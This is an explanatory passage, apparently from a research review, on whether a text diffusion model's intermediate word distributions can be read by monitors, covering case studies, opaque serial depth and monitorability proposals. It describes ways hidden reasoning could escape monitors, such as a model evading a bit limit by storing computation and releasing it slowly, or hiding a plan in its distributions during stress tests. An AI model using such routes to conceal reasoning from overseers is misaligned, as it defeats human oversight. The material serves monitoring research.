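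Engels and colleagues found their cases by watching the distributions during unmodified runs. This shows which candidates were present, but not whether they had any effect. The researchers who repeated the truncation experiment in August 2026 also edited distributions partway through a run and measured how the next step changed.

### One word at several positions

Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma for a function that classifies sequences of balanced brackets. At early steps, the word *bracket* had some probability at many neighbouring positions in the docstring, the description inside the function. It settled in its final places only later. The newline character was spread over an even longer stretch. Engels and colleagues call this spreading token smearing. The network can predict that a word will appear before it can predict where, because the exact position depends on how many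 tokens come before it.

Suppose *bracket* has a probability of 0.2 at each of five neighbouring positions, and another word ranks first at each. *Bracket* is then expected to appear once across the five positions, yet a list of only the top word at each position would omit it. A list of the top three or four words per position would probably include it, but the reader would have to add up its probabilities to find the expected count.

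The model showed no smearing when it filled in a Collatz sequence, in which an even number is followed by its half and an odd number by three times itself plus one. Each number depends on the previous one, so the model could not place later numbers in advance.

### Two versions of a sentence

Another prompt asks how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and tells the model to give its answer before its reasoning. At step 3, the distributions contained two versions of the reply in roughly equal parts. One began with a two-digit number, most likely 12, and the other with a single digit. The extra digit takes up a token, so every later word in the two-digit version is one position further to the right. If the sentence continued with "square numbers lie", the two versions would line up like this:

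| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit version | 1 | 2 | square | numbers |
| One-digit version | 9 | square | numbers | lie |

If the two-digit version is slightly more probable at positions 1 and 3, and the other at positions 2 and 4, the top words read "1 square square lie". The top two words at each position would show both versions, and the regular shift between them makes them easy to separate. Engels and colleagues call this "sequence smearing". They did not test the effect of removing either version, so the case doesn't show that the version that wasn't chosen influenced the final answer.

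By step 4, the model had settled on 9. Over the next three steps, it calculated the square roots of the two limits and changed the answer to 8. There are eight squares, from 21² = 441 to 28² = 784, and including 400 gives 9. The collapse of the two versions comes a step or two later in one figure's caption than in the main text.

The top words at successive steps show that the reasoning came before the final answer, although the finished text puts the answer first and so makes the reasoning look like a justification added afterwards. Readers need the order of the steps to see this, but they don't need the second-choice words.

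In some runs the model kept an early wrong answer, often where correcting it would have changed the number of tokens and so shifted the rest of the sentence. Engels and colleagues suggest that correction may depend on the answer position staying uncertain until the reasoning has settled. If so, the probability of the second choice at that position would help a monitor judge whether the answer could still change.

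### A digit missing from the final text

In a third prompt, the model has to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence and replace any 3 in the units position with "Gold". In the Fibonacci sequence itself, 5, 8, 13, 21 would become 5, 8, 1Gold, 21. The finished text must not contain 13, but the model needs it to calculate 21.

When DiffusionGemma succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, kept it until the later numbers had stopped changing, and then replaced it with *Gold*. The finished text therefore omits a digit that Engels and colleagues consider necessary for the later sums, but a log of the top words at every step would show both the digit and its replacement.

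In some of the failed runs, *Gold* was the second or third most likely word but never the most likely. Someone who saw only the top words would conclude that the instruction had no effect, while the top three would show that the replacement was among the model's candidates. Engels and colleagues suspect that the 3, which the model predicted early and with high confidence, was too hard to displace.

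They infer that the later numbers depend on the written 3 from the order of events. They do not report blocking the digit to see whether the later numbers came out wrong. They note that Gemini 2.5 Pro, an autoregressive model from Google, cannot do this task without written reasoning, which suggests that the task is hard in a single pass. But DiffusionGemma makes several passes, and its feedback could carry the 3 forward as a second choice even if *Gold* were already in the text.

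### Raising a second-choice letter

The August researchers built a task in which a second choice should have a predictable effect. They asked the model to pick any capital letter between A and W, write it, and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. DiffusionGemma consistently answers G and J, although its distribution for the first letter also includes other letters.

Partway through a run, they raised the probability of a different first letter while keeping G the most probable. In their printed example, they raised H, and one step later the top word at the answer position changed from J to K, which is three places after H. Averaged over runs with different random seeds, raising a letter mostly raised the probability of the letter three places after it and lowered that of J.

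Looking only at the most likely word at each position would be misleading here. G is still the most likely word in the edited distribution, so the K that follows looks like a counting error. The two most likely words at the first position would explain the K.

The researchers then raised several letters at once. They counted a trial as successful only if every matching letter gained more than the average for letters that matched other possible first letters. This happened more often than chance would predict. (If each letter had an even chance of passing, all the letters in a set of three would pass one time in eight.) Because a letter could pass by any margin, the test does not show that the network handles several letters as well as one.

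They suggest a simple mechanism. If the network represents the alphabet as 26 points on a circle, moving three places means rotating every point by 3/26 of a full turn. Rotation is linear, so rotating a weighted average gives the same result as averaging the rotated points. With R for the rotation and g, h, j and k for the points that represent the letters,

R(0.6g + 0.4h) = 0.6 · R(g) + 0.4 · R(h) = 0.6j + 0.4k

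A network given a blend of G and H can therefore produce the matching blend of J and K in one operation, without separating the two letters first.

The researchers found no significant effect when the task was to multiply a letter's position by three or to take an absolute value. This fits the explanation, because multiplication is not linear on a circle. The average of two points at 0° and 90° points towards 45°, and tripling that angle gives 135°. Tripling the two angles first gives 0° and 270°, whose average points in the opposite direction, towards 315°. A network that multiplied the blend would therefore get the wrong result. However, the researchers did not report finding such a circle inside DiffusionGemma, and they could not easily find other tasks with parallel effects.

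### A palindrome that changes partway through

Editing a distribution shows what the network can do with a second-choice word, but the edit may give that word more probability than it would naturally have. The same researchers therefore looked for a prompt that would lead the model to use a second choice without editing. They found that it does so when asked for a word-level palindrome, a sentence whose words come in the same order forwards and backwards.

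For the first few steps, the canvas read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all." It then switched to "All for one and one for all." and stayed there. The words of the second sentence started with almost no probability and gradually replaced those of the first. The switch did not happen when, starting at a certain step, the researchers removed the second sentence's words from the distributions.

The switch also corrected a mistake, since the second sentence is a palindrome and the first is not (it reads "all fall leaves when fall leaves all" backwards). A monitor that read the top two words at each position could have detected the better answer before it appeared among the first-choice words.

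The removal seems to have continued at every later step. If so, it suppressed the second sentence even when that sentence would have ranked first. Removing it only while it ranked second would test the effect of a second choice more directly. The experiment also needs a control, such as removing an equal amount of probability from unrelated words. Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026), in *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, used a similar control on four other diffusion models. In failed answers, they changed either the step where the failure seemed to begin or a similar earlier step. Changing the suspected step repaired the answer more often.

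Engels and colleagues looked for cases in which the model holds two sentences with clearly different meanings, and found no convincing ones. In their squares example, the two versions differed mainly in the number and spacing. The palindrome comes closer to such a case, because its two sentences share little except the word *all*.

### Which second choices belong together

The two palindromes have the same number of words and differ in the middle five. The two candidates at each of these positions can be combined in 2⁵ = 32 ways, only two of which produce the palindromes. "All for one and one for all" is famous enough to recognize among them, but the right combination is harder to pick out in most text. Engels and colleagues warn that joining the alternatives at separate positions into coherent sequences may be hard in practice.

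The difficulty is partly mathematical. Suppose the model has to fill the two blanks in "The gate is … …". In the first, *now* has probability 0.60 and *still* has 0.40. In the second, *open* has 0.60 and *shut* has 0.40. At least three probability distributions over the whole phrase fit these numbers.

| Phrase | Gate was shut before | Words independent | Pairs mostly crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| now open | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
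| still shut | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| now shut | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| still open | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

In each column, the phrases with *now* add up to 0.60, and so do the phrases with *open*. In the first column, the gate used to be shut and may have opened since. In the last column, the gate was probably open before. The most likely words are "now open" in all three columns, although that phrase has a probability of only 0.20 in the last. A reader who also saw the second choices, or even the full distribution at each position, could not tell the three columns apart.

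The feedback DiffusionGemma passes from step to step has the same gap. The model computes the feedback for each position from that position's distribution alone, so the feedback does not directly link *now* to *open*. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the sampler also chooses each word without regard to the others it is choosing in the same step, which can produce conflicting words. Unless the exact probabilities encode the links, the network has to infer them again from the context at each step, and a monitor could try to do the same.

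The entropy budget makes such conflicts less likely. A 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.67 nats, far above the budget of 0.1, so the sampler keeps a word at at most one of these two positions and puts a random token in the other. If it keeps *now*, the next prediction can take that word into account. The probability of *open* should then be 1 under the first column, 0.60 under the second and 0.33 under the third.

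This suggests that a researcher could find out which words belong together by pausing a run, fixing one candidate, and seeing which words become more likely elsewhere. The letter experiment worked in much the same way, since raising H at one position raised K at another. But this method needs an extra pass of the network for each candidate, and the displays of the most likely words at each position don't show which words belong together.

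Some questions do not require the links. When Engels and colleagues asked for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis, the first step already gave a probability of almost 100% to padding, the filler after the end of a reply, at all positions beyond 55. The finished reply had 50 tokens. They estimate the length as

expected length = (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p_C)

where pᵢ is the probability of padding at position i and C is the number of positions. If five positions have padding probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the expected length is 2.4 tokens. Averages add up in this way however the positions are linked. In tests with different numbers of sentences, the estimate closely tracked the actual length after one step and was almost exact by step 2.

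### The order in which words settle

Within one DiffusionGemma canvas, later tokens can influence earlier ones, unlike in autoregressive text. *How Transparent Is DiffusionGemma and Why It Matters* therefore distinguishes understanding the state at a given step from understanding how one state led to the next. It concludes that DiffusionGemma's process is still harder to follow than an autoregressive model's, even if its states are readable.

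*Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) recorded when the sampler first kept a token at each position in 600 outputs. It compared this order with the order of the text using Kendall's tau, a score that is 1 for strict left-to-right order and 0 for no relation. Tau was between 0.43 and 0.60 for maths, code, factual questions and open-ended instructions. For JSON, a structured data format, it was −0.04, so a token's position was almost unrelated to when the sampler first kept it.

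Even a complete log only partly shows the order in which the sampler chose tokens. In maths and code, the sampler kept about 20 to 26 tokens per step on average, and the log doesn't show which token in a step came first. The sampler also dropped previously kept tokens 4,524 times, and only 220 of the 600 outputs had no such reversals. A dropped token may return at a later step. Asaria and colleagues logged the entropy of each position but not the competing words, so their results do not show how often a second-choice word replaced the first choice.

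The August researchers replaced some of the model's written reasoning with random tokens at every step and checked whether its final answer changed. On problems where the answer often changed, the answer in normal runs settled only after the reasoning had. On problems where the replacement made little difference, the model usually settled on the answer first and filled in the reasoning afterwards. The finished text can look equally well reasoned in both cases, so telling them apart requires a record of when each part settled. The top words at each step are enough for that.

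### From selected examples to ordinary use

Nobody has measured how often second choices decide an answer. Engels and colleagues list the frequency of the behaviours in their case studies as an open question, and the August researchers chose their letter and palindrome tasks because they expected or found an effect there. Researchers could estimate the frequency by running many ordinary prompts twice with the same random seed, once with full distributions in the feedback and once with only the top words, and comparing each pair of answers.

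There is stronger evidence that the feedback as a whole matters in ordinary use. In *One Block Ahead*, Shen, Ku and colleagues (2026) sped up DiffusionGemma by letting it start on the next canvas while it was still refining the current one. They varied what the next canvas kept from this head start. The table shows how many later passes each early pass saved, averaged over ten benchmarks.

| What the next canvas kept | Passes saved per early pass |
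|---|---|
| Tokens only | 0.25 |
| Feedback only | 0.32 |
| Tokens and feedback | 0.41 |
| Tokens, feedback and place in the step schedule | 0.54 |
| Tokens only, with no feedback during the head start | 0.02 |

The feedback helped more than the tokens, and the head start barely helped without it. Shen and colleagues also tried a version in which the sampler kept no tokens during the head start, so only the feedback could carry progress. It saved 0.32 passes, the same as the other feedback-only version, so someone who read only the canvas would miss much of the model's progress. But these runs used complete distributions, so they do not show whether second choices contributed anything, since the top words in the feedback might have been enough.

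These cases all come from one model, DiffusionGemma. Its autoregressive predecessor, Gemma 4, had learned to continue text from single words, and DiffusionGemma may have retained that behavior. Engels and colleagues caution that other training methods could produce less readable intermediate states.

LAW, the model of Deschenaux and colleagues that passes on only expected embeddings, would make a useful comparison. One of its test tasks is to find a shortest path through a maze, where several paths can be equally short. Mixing moves from different paths could break the route, much as mixing words from the two palindromes breaks the sentence. LAW was the most accurate model on this task with between 2 and 64 passes. It draws the final token at each position independently, so its distributions must largely have settled on one path by then. Deschenaux and colleagues measured its accuracy, but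 a study of its intermediate distributions could show whether several paths have substantial probability at first and how one comes to dominate.

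## Whether a word distribution counts as readable when hidden computation is measured

Case studies can show what DiffusionGemma did in one run, but not how much hidden reasoning a model of its design could do. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposed measuring this by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can run without passing through a state people can read. DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is about the same as Gemma 4's if the state between denoising steps counts as readable, and nearly 29 times as large if it doesn't.

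### Counting the depth of a circuit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers. Independent operations can run in the same round, so the number of rounds needed is the length of the longest path from input to output. Adding four numbers takes three additions but two rounds, because the circuit can add two pairs at once. Complexity theorists believe that some problems, including some kinds of planning, need long chains of operations however much a computer does in parallel.

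One example is a network that takes in one number, passes it through two layers of four units, and outputs one number. Each unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | multiplication, ReLU | 2 |
| Second layer | multiplication, two rounds of addition, ReLU | 4 |
| Output | multiplication, two rounds of addition | 3 |
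| Whole network | | 9 |

Suppose the network runs 48 times, each time taking in the number it has just produced. The longest path then has 48 × 9 = 432 operations. If people can read the number passed between runs, every opaque path ends there, so the opaque serial depth is still 9. A diffusion model has the same structure, with a denoising step in place of the tiny network.

The definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, so published figures are upper bounds, and they depend on which operations count as simple. For Gemma 3 1B, a small autoregressive model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a bound of 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with an automatic calculator. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* counts any function of two 32-bit numbers as one operation and gives a bound of 1,954. Comparing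 models therefore makes sense only when their figures come from the same method.

### DiffusionGemma's two depths

Engels and colleagues ran the calculator on DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 with a context of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Depth (upper bound) | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, state between steps readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, state between steps opaque, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

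The last row is a worst case, because DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps. The two DiffusionGemma figures imply that each step after the first adds 12,435 to the depth. The depth would then be about 160,000 at 12 steps and 210,000 at 16, or roughly 8 to 10 times that of Gemma 4.

The calculator also inflates some of these figures. Both models divide their layers into "experts", each token uses only a few of them, and the software sorts the tokens by expert to save time. Engels and colleagues explain that this sorting adds nothing to the real serial depth, but the calculator counts it. That is probably why the larger Gemma 4 31B, which has no experts, has a calculated depth of only 13,750. Sorting a prompt of 256,000 tokens takes more rounds than sorting a canvas of 256, so the overestimate is probably largest for Gemma 4. Without the overestimate, the ratio for an opaque state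 would be closer to 48.

Both DiffusionGemma figures assume that only finished text passes from one canvas to the next. The faster sampler of Shen and colleagues breaks this assumption, because the next canvas can keep feedback that the network computed while the current canvas was still unsettled. If that feedback is opaque, a hidden path could apparently run through a whole answer. The depth therefore depends on how people run a model as well as on its architecture.

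### Competing standards for a readable state

Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't formally define "readable" and let whoever does the calculation decide what counts. They suggest checking whether people, or an AI model standing in for them, can answer questions about the computation from the state alone. They also suggest checking whether training pushed the state to imitate human text, with little reward for anything else.

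They count the intermediate outputs of text diffusion models as readable by the training criterion, along with the mixtures of words in soft thinking. Their argument for diffusion depends on training the network one denoising step at a time, so that training never rewards one step for helping a later one. Gao says that DiffusionGemma's feedback may let the training signal reach earlier steps, in which case the model would fail this condition.

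*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, which comes from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets a stricter standard. Its main proposal accepts only "natural-language-rooted" states, which have to meet four conditions:

- The model learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- They contain only tokens whose meanings come from that training, so invented symbols and mixtures of tokens don't qualify.
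- The developer has not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.
- No training signal flows back through them from later computation.

A developer can check these conditions before training by looking at the architecture, the training plan and the intended use. Ordinary reinforcement learning never changes whether a word distribution counts as readable, even if it makes the text illegible.

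An appendix considers replacing all four conditions with a limit on the number of bits that a model outputs at a time. This rule would be easier to state formally, but it would accept a model that reasons one invented symbol at a time, even though nobody could read the symbols. A model could also evade the limit by computing thousands of bits in one pass, storing them in memory, and outputting them a few at a time in later passes that compute almost nothing. One suggested remedy is to limit the total number of bits in proportion to the total computation.

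### One word, eight words or a full distribution

The two standards classify these models' intermediate states differently. The paper accepts diffusion models that pass on only tokens under its main proposal, and it rejects full distributions and DiffusionGemma. It does not discuss a list of eight words with probabilities, so the middle row below is an inference from its rules. The bit counts use DiffusionGemma's vocabulary and canvas.

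| State at each position | Bits per position | Bits per canvas | Natural-language-rooted? | Within a bit limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 18 | 4,608 | yes | one position yes, a canvas no |
| Eight words with probabilities | about 270 | about 70,000 | no | one position perhaps, a canvas no |
| Full distribution | up to 45,000 | up to 11.5 million | no | no |

The paper sets no exact bit limit. It treats one sentence per pass as acceptable and 10,000 tokens as worrying, and it says the bits-only rule would classify language diffusion models as opaque. Eight words with probabilities take about as many bits as 15 tokens, roughly a sentence. A soft-thinking model that passes on such a list, one position at a time, might therefore satisfy the bit limit. It would still fail under the main proposal, because the average of several embeddings is not an input the model receives from ordinary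 text.

Whether the state counts as natural-language-rooted also depends on how the network takes in the list. The state could qualify if the system wrote out "open 60%, ajar 30%" and the network read this as ordinary text. It would not qualify if the system turned the same list back into an expected embedding, even though a person would see the same words and numbers.

SSD-LM is harder to classify. In its greedy and sampling modes, each step passes all its information to the next through one chosen word per position. However, the network receives that word only as part of a noisy mixture. The paper counts continuous diffusion models as opaque because their states are noisy embeddings, but it does not cover models that choose a word before adding noise.

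Another of the paper's rules allows a model to be replaced with a shallower circuit when calculating depth only if the outputs stay materially the same, and equal benchmark scores are not enough. The eight-word cut of Engels and colleagues preserves benchmark scores, but by this rule it does not lower the depth of the released model, which still passes the tail to the next step. A developer who always ran the model with the cut would have a better claim to the lower DiffusionGemma figure, at least under the looser standard of Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

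### A finding about one trained model

The strict standard has the advantage of not depending on how a particular model turned out, whereas the figure of 1.1 comes from tests of one set of weights. Engels and colleagues point out that DiffusionGemma's design pulls the feedback towards the embeddings of actual words, and that a different architecture might not. A lot of reinforcement learning could also make the states less readable, because it rewards whatever leads to a good answer, whether or not people can follow it.

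Engels and colleagues tested DiffusionGemma after reinforcement learning, but that training also taught the model to finish in fewer steps, which pushed its distributions towards single words. A developer who trained for accuracy alone, with many steps and a larger canvas, might get the opposite result, so DiffusionGemma's good result is weak evidence about a model trained that way.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* says that work like that of Engels and colleagues is worthwhile, but that interpreting internal states probably can't fully replace readable reasoning and will probably work less well in larger models.

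Neither standard covers whether a reader can follow how one state leads to the next. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7" with no reason shown.

### Repeating the tests on new models

Engels and colleagues ask developers to run the same "transparency audits" on each new model of this kind. The depth calculation takes seconds and needs only the architecture. The other tests need a finished model, so a developer would find out only after training that the model's states had become unreadable.

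Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe another test, replacing a state with a paraphrase and checking whether performance drops. For a word distribution, one could swap the probabilities of near-synonyms such as *shut* and *closed*. If the network used only the meanings of the words, its answers should hardly change. Performance can also drop because the paraphrased states are unfamiliar, so it would help to fine-tune the model briefly on such states first.

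In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks AI companies to publish externally verified depth figures and to let outside experts review their evidence on monitorability, for example every six months and whenever a new design greatly increases depth. The reviews would also cover internal prototypes that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.

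It also recommends stress tests in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Testers would start with a simple instruction, then try optimised prompts and fine-tuning. These tests would reveal more about hidden reasoning than benchmark scores do, because ordinary benchmarks give a model no incentive to hide anything. Researchers could train DiffusionGemma to plan within its distributions without revealing the plan in its text, then check whether cutting each position to eight words removes the plan. Engels and colleagues list training such a model as future work.

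If a model is safe to use only when its distributions are readable, a monitor also has to read them in everyday use. Engels and colleagues note that this would make monitoring prompts much longer and more expensive. The table gives estimates of the added length, based on the average answer lengths and numbers of passes in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*.

| Benchmark | Tokens in the answer | Denoising steps | Top words at every step | Eight words per position |
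|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 883 | about 40 | 10,000 | 82,000 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5,647 | about 420 | 108,000 | 860,000 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 11,622 | about 915 | 234,000 | 1.9 million |

For an average Codeforces answer, the top words alone would nearly fill a context of 256,000 tokens. Showing only the positions that changed since the last step would shorten the record. A company could also store the full record and have the monitor open it only when the finished text looks suspicious. This would take much less compute, but it would miss any case where the model left the suspicious part out of the text.
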